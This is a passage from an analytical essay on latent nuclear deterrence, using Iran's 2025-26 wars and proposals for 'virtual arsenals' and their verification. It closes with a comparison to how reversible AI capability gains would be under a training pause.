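American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, mentions technical discussions due to start in Vienna the following week. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

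Brewer describes this campaign, which followed large protests in Iran early in the year, as an attempt to topple the government and destroy its conventional forces. President Trump has said he also wanted to prevent an Iranian bomb. Iran fought back harder than in 2025, hitting American bases and energy installations in the Gulf and taking control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

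In June the two governments negotiated a memorandum to end the war. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), Iran would reopen the strait and at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive some sanctions without ending them permanently. Fighting soon interrupted this effort, according to the headline of Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

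By November the United States and Iran were talking again. Salem (2026) reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* that Trump called new American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress.

### Why Israel was not deterred

Iran had the capability, and the stakes were high enough for its threat to be believable. Brewer offers several reasons why Israel attacked anyway:

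- Israel's government accepted more risk after the Hamas attack and was increasingly worried by Iran's weapons research.
- Iran had answered earlier attacks weakly, so Israel may have doubted that it would build a bomb.
- Israeli intelligence was good enough to give confidence that Israel would notice an attempt and could bomb the plants before Iran finished.
- Hezbollah and the Iranian missile force could no longer retaliate as they might have in 2023.
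- Trump was willing to approve an attack, and Biden had not been.

Of these points, the confidence in detection is the most damaging to latent deterrence in general. A threat to build a weapon in several months deters little if the enemy can watch the work and bomb it within days. In Schell's terms, Israel expected Iran's rebuilding time to lengthen greatly as soon as the war began.

Brewer also asks why Israel spared Iran's main nuclear plants in October 2024, when it was already bombing other targets in the country. He thinks American opposition explains this better than fear of an Iranian bomb. But he says American officials feared escalation, which might have included Iran leaving the treaty or building a weapon. If so, Iran's latent capability may have restrained Israel indirectly, by worrying the United States, on which Israel depended. This protection ended when an American president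 took a different view of the risk.

He finds more broadly that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew between 2023 and 2025. The pattern is real, and having a threshold capability helped bring on the first attack. But Iran was also losing its allies and air defences over the same period, and those losses alone might have brought an attack. The war of 2026 fits the pattern badly, because Iran suffered a larger attack after losing much of its latent capability. Brewer attributes that attack partly to the weakness that the first strikes had exposed.

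### Whether Iran refutes Fuhrmann's theory

In War on the Rocks in August 2026, Fuhrmann revisited his argument and kept its three conditions for success: the means to make fissile material, high stakes, and restraint that reassures others. He still thought Germany, the Netherlands and Japan were well placed to benefit. Few foreign observers, if any, believe these countries are secretly building a bomb.

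Iran clearly met the conditions on material and stakes. Brewer argues that, on balance, it also met the remaining condition, because Khamenei had not ordered a bomb, a point on which American and Israeli intelligence agreed. If so, latency should have deterred the attack, and the case is evidence against the theory.

The disagreement depends on whether restraint means what a government has decided or what its enemies believe. Iran may have been restrained in the first sense, but by June 2025 it had not reassured its enemies. Its officials had threatened to change doctrine, and its scientists were secretly doing weapons research. Trump dismissed his own director of national intelligence's testimony that Iran was not building a weapon, saying, "I don't care what she said." The second sense seems the better one, because Fuhrmann's wording in August is about reassuring others and deterrence depends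 on what the attacker believes. In that sense, Iran looks like a failure of the kind his theory predicts. His statistical work had already found a significant risk of preventive attack for states racing towards a bomb, and Iran looked much like such a state to Israel.

This defence could make the theory impossible to refute unless researchers use evidence from before the attack to judge how reassured a rival was. They could do this for Iran, because American officials complained about its stockpile and weapons research through much of 2024.

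One case should change anyone's view only modestly. Suppose a believer in latent deterrence thought that a state in Iran's position had a 20% chance of suffering such an attack, while a sceptic thought 60%. Someone who initially considered them equally likely to be right should now be 75% confident in the sceptic's view. But if the believer had classed Iran as unrestrained and also predicted 60%, the attack would not favour either view.

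Iran's case gives more support to Volpe's argument that states very close to a bomb struggle to reassure others. In talks with Iran, the United States demanded more restrictions and inspection as the programme advanced, and Iranian leaders could not accept them politically. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (2026), Brewer said he was fairly confident that no country would see Iran as a model for latent deterrence.

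### What Iran has left to rebuild with

The best-known figure for Iran's surviving material, 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, is an IAEA estimate for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency has repeated it since because it has nothing newer. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. If Iran enriched the whole stock to weapons grade, it would have enough for about ten bombs. Much of it probably survived, as Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution*, but the IAEA does not know how much remains or where it is.

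| What a bomb would need | Position before the strikes | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 440.9 kg at up to 60%, 184.1 kg at up to 20% | Much of the 60% uranium probably survived; its location is unknown |
| Enrichment plants | Three working, one newly declared | Three destroyed or badly damaged; inspectors have never seen the fourth |
| Centrifuges | Number uncertain, as inspectors lost access to the workshops in February 2021 | Still unknown |
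| Weapons experts | Some working on modelling, explosives and metallurgy | Israel killed some of them in June 2025 |

The uranium, then, may have survived better than the plants. Enriching it from 60% to 90% would take little more work, so a hidden workshop with a small fraction of Natanz's capacity might produce enough for one bomb, if Iran could get the uranium out of the tunnels. Brewer notes that 60% uranium could even be used in a crude device without further enrichment.

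The enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors were due to visit in 2025 is therefore a particular worry. Diplomats have said they believe it is in the tunnel network, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location remained unknown (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked, but did not say whether it had contained nuclear material. That month the agency also used commercial satellite images to observe regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The vehicles might have been recovering the uranium, moving it, or doing something unrelated.

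The effect of killing the scientists is harder to estimate. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right about tacit knowledge, losing a few experienced people could delay a programme more than losing documents would. But Iran worked on weapons before 2003 and reportedly tried to preserve parts of that effort, so others may know enough to build a crude device.

Inspectors can now verify little of this. They left Iran in June 2025 and returned to the undamaged Bushehr power station at the end of August. In September Iran signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections, but cancelled it on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information. By late February 2026 the inspectors had visited every undamaged site that held nuclear material, but none of the damaged ones. The second war then began, and in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting they inspected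 only Bushehr.

The IAEA normally aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. By November it had been unable to check Iran's stockpile for 17 months. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Iran had argued in February that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspection impossible.

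Damage from the second war seems to have added little to this picture. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant. Reuters reported in *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026), published by The Algemeiner, that the IAEA had made no major changes to its assessment after three months of war. This is weak evidence that nothing had changed, because the agency's inspectors could not get in.

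Official estimates of Iran's time to a weapon, like those for Japan, need careful reading because they measure different things. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, said Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in one or two weeks. In June 2025 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could produce a weapon in a few months to a year. He was defending a decision to attack, so he had a reason to make the danger sound close.

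Both estimates assumed that Iran could reach its stockpile and that its plants worked, so neither describes its position now. If Iran can recover the 60% uranium and has a small working plant, it might have a crude bomb within a year. If the uranium is inaccessible and the centrifuges are gone, Iran would probably need several years, and Hymans's history of slow programmes suggests that it might need longer. Bombing appears to have lengthened Iran's likely rebuilding time, but it has also made that time much harder for outsiders to estimate.

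### The argument inside Iran over building a bomb

Before 2024, Iranian officials rarely spoke publicly about building a bomb. After the exchange of fire with Israel in April 2024, the idea spread beyond hardliners to moderate conservative newspapers and even some reformists. In October, 39 of the 290 members of parliament called for a change in defence doctrine. That month or soon afterwards, Kharrazi said that Iran could already make nuclear weapons and that Khamenei's fatwa was the only obstacle.

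American intelligence agencies saw two causes, according to Brewer. A long-standing taboo was weakening, and Iranians believed their country had fallen behind its enemies militarily. In January 2025 the agencies assessed that pressure was growing on Khamenei to restart the programme he had stopped in 2003. These are an adversary's judgements, but they included the less convenient finding that he had not decided to restart it.

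The strikes gave supporters of a bomb an obvious argument, since Iran had borne the burdens of a nuclear programme without getting a deterrent from it. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei and a former defence minister, said on Iranian television that he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* reports the remark. Its publisher, INSS, is an Israeli research institute, but Shamkhani was speaking publicly to an Iranian audience. His regret over a missed opportunity does not amount to recommending a bomb now, when Israel might detect the work.

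Iranian officials have meanwhile remained more cautious. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported their statements that the country was no longer enriching uranium, a claim inspectors cannot confirm. The fatwa may also carry less weight because its author, Ali Khamenei, no longer leads the country. His son Mojtaba was supreme leader by November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue* (2026).

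Outsiders mostly have to infer what the new leadership wants. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested in September that Iran's case for a weapon might be growing, and reported new concern about Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site that Trump had repeatedly threatened to bomb. An Iranian leader could reasonably conclude from the two wars that a finished bomb might have prevented them, or that trying to finish one now might start a third.

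### How far Iran resembles a disarmed state

Deterrence was harder for Iran than it would be for the disarmed states in Schell's proposal, because Iran faced the United States, which has nuclear weapons, and Israel, which almost everyone believes has them. A first Iranian bomb would have left both countries with an advantage, whereas in a disarmed world it would have given Iran a nuclear monopoly.

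Iran also lacked the agreed right to prepare that Schell's treaty would have given it. Iran did its weapons research in secret, so when foreign intelligence agencies found it, the research looked like evidence of a plan to build a bomb. Legal preparations under inspection would remove some, but not all, of that suspicion.

The risks of attacking were also unequal, because Israel could bomb Iran's plants without losing its own deterrent. If two disarmed states had similar plants, each could retaliate against the other's, so both might hesitate. They might instead hurry, as in Schelling's race, if each thought that a first strike could destroy most of the other's capacity.

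Some of the evidence depends less on these differences. Conventional weapons wrecked large enrichment plants, including underground ones, as Schelling had expected they could. Material in deep tunnels was harder to destroy. The attack also ended most inspections. Losing them would be more serious in a disarmed world, because every state would rely on inspectors to learn whether its rivals had begun to rearm. A state that bombed a plant on suspicion might also never find out what had been inside.

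## Keeping rebuilding capabilities equal, protected and inspected

Virtual arsenals would be more stable than Iran's threshold capability was, provided that rivals could rebuild about equally fast, nobody could destroy the factories, and inspectors could tell when someone had started rebuilding early. Governments would also have to keep the factories and their staff ready for decades without making a bomb. Each of these requirements would be difficult to meet alone, and some of them conflict.

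### Equal rebuilding times

Michael Mazarr supported virtual arsenals, but Ford quotes him as calling differences in reaction time perhaps their most serious challenge. Each extra month a victim takes to rebuild extends the violator's monopoly by a month, and in the two-state game the slower country must trust the other more before it can safely hold back.

The nuclear powers would start with very unequal stocks of plutonium. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (IPFM, 2026), by an international panel of experts, estimates that Russia has about 88 tonnes in weapons or available for them. The United States has 38.4 tonnes, France about 6, Britain 3.2 and China about 3. Britain has declared another 116.8 tonnes as civilian, so a treaty that removed only military plutonium would leave Britain with more than Russia now has for weapons. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes, all under international safeguards.

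Declaring material surplus doesn't necessarily make it less useful for weapons. Most of the 49.4 tonnes of plutonium that the United States doesn't count as directly available for weapons is still in the form of weapon components. In 2025 the United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium, and Russia formally left the two countries' disposal agreement.

Countries' capacity to produce warheads is also unequal. The research group NIPP (2025) quotes a bipartisan American commission's finding that Russia has significant surplus capacity to design and produce warheads. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation notes that much about China's production capacity remains unknown, so other countries would find it hard to match.

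Missiles and aircraft also affect how soon a rebuilt warhead becomes a threat. Perkovich and Acton cite a 2007 survey that listed 32 states known or believed to have ballistic missiles. A treaty could ban these missiles, but a state without cruise missiles or a modern air force might then demand that its rivals give those up as well.

Governments would also try to rebuild faster. Herman Kahn gave the example of an American tank turret, which was best cast in one piece, but only a few foundries could do that, while almost any foundry could cast one in several pieces. Similarly, a country that expected to rebuild in a hurry would prefer a slightly worse warhead that it could assemble quickly, and might make some of the parts before the treaty took effect. Common technical standards could prevent this in theory, but Ford finds it very hard to imagine governments agreeing on them, since they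 would have to cover secret designs and military procedures.

Even perfectly matched countries would not all feel safe if two of them might combine against a third. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the numbers of weapons a month that countries X, Y and Z could build. X can match the other two together only if *x* is at least *y* + *z*, and Y only if *y* is at least *x* + *z*. Adding the two conditions shows that *z* can't be more than zero, so X and Y can both feel safe only if Z can't build any weapons, which Z would presumably not accept.

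### Protecting the factories

Schell wrote that the capacity to rearm had to survive an attack by whoever rearmed first. An armed submarine on patrol meets this standard fairly well, because an enemy has to find it before destroying it. Ford contrasts it with a virtual version, in which the warhead is in pieces in a depot, the missile is in storage and the submarine is mothballed at a pier. An enemy could stop rearmament by hitting the assembly plant, the port or any other link between them.

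If rebuilding depends on five sites, each with an 80% chance of surviving an attack, and the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five survive is about 33%. With a duplicate of each site, the chance that at least one of every pair survives is about 82%. But the country then has to pay for ten sites, and inspectors have to watch all of them.

The United States has instead cut the number of sites doing weapons work, from 15 in 1980 to eight by 2005. American weapons engineers told Ford that a very simple conventional attack on Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, would immediately cripple the whole weapons complex.

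Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz thought that modern tunnelling made it possible to bury rebuilding capabilities beyond the reach of attack. The attacks on Iran support their view for stored material, because much of the uranium in deep tunnels probably survived. Their view looks weaker for factories, because the bombing wrecked underground enrichment plants. A country would also need working roads, communications and people to connect its tunnels.

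Schell's other solution was to disperse the production facilities once rearmament began. Perkovich and Acton point out that he also wanted intrusive inspections of those facilities, from which an enemy would learn where to strike before they could be moved. Mazarr called this a "powerful dilemma" and wasn't sure it could be resolved. The problem is probably worse for small depots and mobile equipment than for large factories, which foreign satellites may well find without inspections.

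### What inspectors could count

Inspectors already know how to count missiles, bombers and large buildings, but warheads are harder to count. In the scheme that Perkovich and Acton describe as a rough consensus, each country declares where its warheads are, and inspectors tag the containers without opening them and check a random sample against the declaration. A country could cheat by filling some containers with dummies and keeping the real warheads. If 10 of 1,000 containers held dummies, a check of 100 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one, and a check of 300 about 97%.

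The inspectors would still have to recognise a dummy without learning how the warhead works. American and Russian researchers have studied "information barriers" for this purpose. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container, and a filter shows the result only as a green or red light. In one version, the light turns green if the container holds more than an agreed minimum of plutonium. If the minimum were 4 kg and each warhead held 5 kg, the owner could remove almost 1 kg from each and still pass, secretly keeping nearly a tonne of plutonium from 1,000 warheads.

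No sampling scheme can find a warhead that its owner never declared. Inspectors would have to compare all the material a country ever made with what it now has, and even honest records don't add up. Britain and the United States both checked their own stocks between 1994 and 2002:

| Tonnes | US plutonium | US enriched uranium | UK plutonium | UK enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| According to records | 102.3 | 623.5 | 3.22 | 21.64 |
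| Actual holdings | 99.5 | 620.3 | 3.51 | 21.86 |
| Missing | 2.8 | 3.2 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| Beyond checking, mainly used in tests | More than 3.4 | More than 10 | More than 0.2 | More than 0.6 |

The American uranium figures count only uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Britain found more material than its records showed, which suggests that bad bookkeeping can explain much of the discrepancy. But Perkovich and Acton say the missing American material would be enough for around a thousand warheads. The missing plutonium alone weighs nearly as much as China's whole estimated military stock. A former Chinese nuclear official told one of the two writers that the uncertainties in the American and Russian inventories exceeded everything China had ever produced.

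The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium as enough for a possible bomb. To account for American or Russian uranium that closely, inspectors would need a measurement error below 0.01%, which is unattainable. UNIDIR's *Addressing disparities in a non-discriminatory fissile material treaty* (2023) suggests that negotiators might have to adjust such thresholds for states that already have nuclear weapons. Adjusting them is reasonable while those states keep their arsenals, but after disarmament a few missing kilograms could give one state a nuclear monopoly.

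Physical evidence can narrow the uncertainty. The graphite in a reactor changes as it absorbs radiation, so samples show roughly how much plutonium the reactor made. VeSPoTec, a German research project on verification, reports that scientists have tested this method at Trawsfynydd, a British reactor. The method doesn't work on 11 of the world's 45 plutonium-production reactors, which used heavy water instead of graphite, and the methods for those reactors and for enrichment plants are much less accurate. Jung (2026), in *Nuclear archaeology with reprocessing waste*, describes a newer method that uses the waste from plutonium extraction to work out how a reactor once operated. These techniques work best if the plant and its waste still exist, so governments that might want to disarm in forty years have a reason to preserve both now.

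Inspectors could also ask to search a suspicious site at short notice, if they knew where to look. When Perkovich and Acton wrote, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had ever used its right to demand such a search. Surprise can also be hard to achieve. Iran learned that inspectors were coming before their plane left Vienna, because the airline sent the passenger list to Tehran.

Foreign intelligence agencies might know where to look, but they are reluctant to share what they know. Britain and the United States learned of Libya's secret centrifuge programme in 2000. The IAEA did not find out until 2003, and reportedly heard from television news that Libya was giving up the programme.

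### When legal work looks like cheating

Under Schell's treaty, a country that was rearming would look much like one holding a permitted drill. If a country holds four drills a year and has a 1% chance of rearming each year, only about one in 400 bursts of activity is rearmament. A rival would start a needless arms race if it reacted to every burst, and would miss actual rearmament if it learned to ignore them.

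Advance notice of drills would help a little, although a violator could announce its rearmament as a drill. A better rule would require states to practise with dummy cores and keep all real fissile material under seal elsewhere. Inspectors could then watch the seals, which are much easier to interpret than engineers' behaviour, but hidden fissile material would defeat this rule too.

Ford worries about a vicious circle in which doubts about inspection make governments want more preparations, and the preparations make inspection harder. He also notes that inspectors would need weapons designers to help them interpret what they saw. The Acheson-Lilienthal board had reached the same conclusion in 1946, when it proposed that its international authority do research on atomic explosives. But working for the inspectorate would keep a country's experts in practice, which would help that country if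 it decided to rearm.

### A weapons complex that makes no weapons

Before building a reserve, a government would have to decide how many weapons it might need, and Ford found little sign that anyone had thought seriously about this. A few crude bombs might be enough to threaten cities, but a country planning to destroy a rival's weapons plants would want accurate missiles and small warheads, as well as ground-penetrating bombs if the plants were buried. Protecting weapons plants from attack could therefore push other countries towards larger and more sophisticated reserves.

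When the United States moved production of a warhead component to Sandia in the 1990s, it decided halfway through that it also wanted to be able to reactivate stored warheads, so it had to change the new factory's design. Sandia's staff later advised planners to size such plants for the high end of what they might need. That advice is sensible for one country, but its neighbours would see a factory much larger than the country seemed to need.

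Skilled staff are probably harder to keep than buildings. In the late 1990s, 34% of scientists and engineers in the American weapons complex were over 50, compared with 20% in the country as a whole. Britain's weapons workforce had fallen to about a third of its Cold War peak by 2005. Britain set out to recruit 1,000 scientists and now spreads its work over long, slow production runs. Russia rebuilds its warheads so often that few are more than 10 or 15 years old. Britain and Russia both keep their staff in practice by having them work on real warheads, which a disarmed country could not do.

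A country could make rebuilding easier by choosing a simpler warhead design before it disarms. American experts told Ford that France had tested a simplified warhead in the 1990s, shortly before signing the ban on nuclear tests, to have a design that was easier to make and maintain. Other countries have also signed the test ban, so they might now have to choose from designs they tested long ago.

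The military would need practice as well. In 2007 an American bomber crew flew nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country without knowing it, and Air Force investigators blamed a decline in attention to nuclear work since 1991. A crew that had never handled a live weapon would presumably make more mistakes, particularly in a crisis.

Bombers are the simplest delivery system to keep, because they have other uses and pilots can train with dummy weapons. Long-range missiles cost more. According to The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon’s High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul*, the estimated cost of Sentinel, the next American land-based missile, rose from $78 billion to over $141 billion, and its first deployment was delayed by at least two years. A disarmed country might pay for such missiles if they carried conventional warheads, but they would then be good weapons for attacking its rivals'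 factories.

Halting warhead production while keeping the weapons complex ready would not save much money. After the United States roughly halved its rate of warhead production in the early 1990s, a government study found that the cost of the complex had hardly changed, because most of the cost was fixed. Peter Wilson, one of the RAND analysts, expected politicians to lose interest in the reserve if a disarmament treaty succeeded. They would be funding something expensive that they hoped never to use, and every peaceful year would make it look less necessary.

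### Missile defences

Keith Payne, an American strategist, argued that missile defences would protect the factories and reduce what a violator could gain before others caught up. The Bush administration similarly argued in 2007 that weapons would be less tempting to build if they were harder to deliver, and that even a defence that eventually failed would give other governments time to respond.

A defence that stops 80% of missiles would still have about a 67% chance of letting through at least one of five. That might be tolerable for a weapons plant with a duplicate elsewhere, but not for a city. The same defence would be a serious problem if the violator had it, because a country that wanted ten warheads to reach their targets would need to fire about 50. At two new weapons a month, building them would take 25 months instead of five.

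Some analysts therefore thought a treaty might have to ban missile defences. Harald Müller, the German critic of virtual arsenals, instead proposed keeping each country's defences much too small to stop the combined missiles of all the others. A lone violator's defences could not then protect it, provided the other countries agreed to rebuild and act together.

### If more countries want virtual arsenals

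Those other countries might instead start virtual arsenals of their own, which is the "wildfire" that Brad Roberts feared. Wilson suggested limiting deliberate programmes to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. This would be simpler, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would have to give up their real weapons without being allowed virtual arsenals in return.

Cost might limit how many states keep a rebuilding reserve, even without a rule. Ford thinks perhaps only a handful of rich states could afford one that could survive an attack. But poorer states could still build cheap, vulnerable reserves, which are the most dangerous kind because their owners would have to use them early or lose them.

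### The American trial

The United States has been trying a limited version of this since the 1990s, while keeping its nuclear weapons. In 1994 the Clinton administration kept a store of spare warheads as a hedge, and by 2010 the government was planning to replace many of them with restored weapons plants. The Bush administration said in 2007 that it would keep some spares until the plants were restored, in case of a technical fault or a new threat.

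New factories were supposed to come before cuts in spare warheads, but mostly they haven't. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) estimates that the country has about 1,770 warheads deployed and 1,930 in storage, so spares still outnumber deployed warheads. Ford put the total at just over 5,000 in 2010. The stockpile has therefore shrunk by roughly a quarter. New production can't be the main reason, since the large plutonium plant at Savannah River may not open until 2035, so the United States had probably kept more spares than it needed.

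Using spare warheads is also a much faster hedge than building new ones. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) notes that each American land-based missile carries one warhead but could carry more. Adding one to each of the 400 missiles would use 400 warheads from storage. The planned plutonium plants would need five years to make 400 cores at 80 a year.

The United States is slowly building the plants. In October 2026, ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026) reported the official baseline cost of $23.5 billion for the main building at Savannah River alone. The next month, the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced that the country could make a specialised weapons material for the first time in 20 years. As with Fogbank, the capability had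 lapsed while the country still had thousands of warheads.

The purpose of the plants has changed, however. Kadlec (2026), a Pentagon official, told Congress in April that the United States would speed up its warhead and infrastructure programmes whenever possible, and did not mention replacing spares in that testimony. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reported that the Trump administration did not plan a formal nuclear posture review, the kind of document earlier governments had used to explain the policy. Coghlan (2026), writing for a campaign group that opposes the plants, argues in *Nuclear Watchdog Sues for Plutonium Pit Production “Special Study”* that all the new cores are for new weapons and none are for maintaining the existing stockpile. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, add that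 government advisers found the plutonium in existing warheads was ageing slowly and did not put the warheads' present performance in doubt.

Lyons (2026), who supports a stronger arsenal, argues in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency* that current programmes mostly replace old systems without making the reserve significantly more responsive. The trial has not shown that factories can replace stored warheads, because no administration has yet relied on them to do so. It does show that a government can build production capacity to allow reductions and then use it for another purpose, which rivals in a disarmed world would have to take into account.

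### Slower rebuilding, or an international force

A virtual arsenal could be less ready than Schell wanted. Perkovich and Acton use "surge capability" for a minimal version that would take months, not weeks, to produce a small force. It would need fewer trained people on standby but might not reassure allies enough to stop them from building their own weapons. Michael Quinlan, the former British defence official, thought that a few states with modest nuclear arsenals would be more stable than any virtual arsenals.

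States could also give their last weapons to an international body. Roger Speed, an American analyst, proposed in 1994 that states first keep small arsenals but let the UN Security Council decide on their use, with the permanent members keeping their vetoes. Later, states would hand the weapons to an international force, and the permanent members would give up their vetoes. The force would deter any state that had hidden or built a bomb, so no state would need to race to rebuild.

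An international nuclear force would avoid the problem of making rebuilding times equal, but Perkovich and Acton doubt that any nuclear power would agree to it. India, Pakistan and Israel would almost certainly demand an equal say. Some countries would fear that the international body might use the weapons, while others would think this so unlikely that the force would deter nobody. Governments willing to trust such a body with their survival would already have settled most of the disputes for which they wanted nuclear weapons. Schelling's objection that nobody would believe a threat to use the force against a major power also applies.

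### What a treaty could settle

Negotiators could ease several of these conflicts, though not remove them:

| Conflict | What states could agree | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection reveals targets | Declare only deep or duplicated sites, with inspectors at the entrances; limit weapons that could destroy them | Enemies would know where the sites were |
| Drills look like rearmament | Give notice, use dummy cores and seal real material elsewhere | A hidden core could replace a dummy |
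| Rebuilding times differ | Set equal limits on stored cores, military plutonium and assembly plants | Differences in skill, design and civilian industry |
| Inspectors can't see secret designs | Declassify how much plutonium or uranium each warhead contains | The figures might help other countries build a bomb |
| Defences shield a violator | Keep each country's defences small compared with everyone else's missiles | The others would have to act together |

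Uncertainty about past production is harder to resolve through negotiation. A government can allow inspectors into every building and still be unable to explain where three tonnes of plutonium went in the 1950s. The other states would have to either accept the risk that some of it was hidden or keep the ability to rebuild their own weapons quickly.

Ford suggests that this may be a "Catch-22", because governments might agree on all this only once they trusted each other enough that they no longer needed virtual arsenals. Mazarr thought that states could accept virtual arsenals with no more trust than they had just after the Cold War. He may be right about limits on things that inspectors can count, since the United States and Russia have accepted such limits before. With no more trust than that, they seem less likely to accept equality in skills and secret designs, or each other's word about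 missing plutonium.

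## Whether AI capability gains can be reversed

Some researchers want governments to stop the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI), at least for a time. As with nuclear disarmament, this raises the questions of what would remain afterwards and how soon someone could regain the forbidden capability. Governments could count and even destroy AI chips, much as they can close an enrichment plant. Most of the other things needed to build AI are information, which is far harder to remove.

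An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very long list of numbers called weights. To train one, a developer starts with random weights and has computers adjust them as the computers process enormous amounts of text and other data. Training a leading model takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations involved in training. After training, anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

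### Stopping and going back

An AI pause is an agreed or imposed halt to training or developing AI systems beyond a set level. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks developing superhuman AI could lead to human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (a widely used AI chip), or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a monitored site. The treaty would also stop research that makes general-purpose AI more capable.

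However, people could keep using existing models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would forbid training another model on that scale, but it would not forbid running R1.

An AI pause would halt capability gains, whereas nuclear disarmament aims to remove weapons that already exist. Rivals of a disarmed state worry about how soon it could have weapons again. An AI pause would leave capability at today's level, and the worry would be how soon someone could go beyond it. To reverse the gains, governments would also have to make existing systems unavailable.

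Scher and colleagues also considered a harsher treaty than the one they chose, and compared the two using the nuclear concept of "breakout time". A country that abandons the treaty might be able to build more powerful AI quickly if the chips survive, but rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments had decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them. They chose the milder version because it keeps the benefits of existing AI and seemed politically easier.

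| What remains after a halt | Could governments remove it? | Could they monitor it? | Would it fade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights | No | Only large-scale use | No |
| Unreleased weights | Perhaps, but nobody could prove it | Partly, at the companies that hold them | No |
| Chips | Yes, at great cost | Yes, in large clusters | Chip-making skill might, if the factories closed |
| Data | Some private collections | Hardly | Not while copies exist |
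| Published methods | No | No, but they could watch for new research | Unlikely |
| Skilled people | No | Partly, through interviews and whistle-blowers | Over decades |

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, rated 15 developments by how easily governments could reverse them. He considered five almost impossible to reverse: further gains in training efficiency, new ways of building AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that can operate without people. Barnett also works at MIRI, and the ratings are his judgements. But his reasons for the ratings that involve model weights are mostly simple facts about computers and don't depend on his view of the danger.

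### Why released weights are the hardest to recall

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 16 chips that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored could hold such a model.

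Suppose 10,000 people download a model, and 99.9% of them delete it when their governments ask. Ten copies remain, and any one of them is enough to replace the other 9,990. Plutonium is easier to control in this respect. Enough for a bomb may fit in a freezer, but nobody can make more by copying it, and inspectors can compare what a country produced with what it still has. There is no equivalent sum for weights. (This comparison is an inference from the properties of plutonium and software, and does not come from Barnett.)

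Weights that a company has never released are easier to guard, but rivals could not be sure that the company had deleted them. Barnett explains that ordinary training spreads many copies of a model across different chips and saves intermediate versions. A developer could also extract a copy from secure hardware more easily than an outsider could. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A company might therefore delete its best model as promised, and other governments might still suspect that it had kept a copy.

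How far a recall could reverse capability gains depends on how good the released models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models' scores on a common index on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored as high as the best closed model had 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

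Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. The forum study *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen.

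If every company deleted its closed models tomorrow, open-weight models would remain, and the best AI available to the public would fall back by three to ten months. Each new open-weight release raises the minimum capability that would remain, and nothing lowers it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government considered banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it. Even a strict ban would only have kept that minimum from rising.

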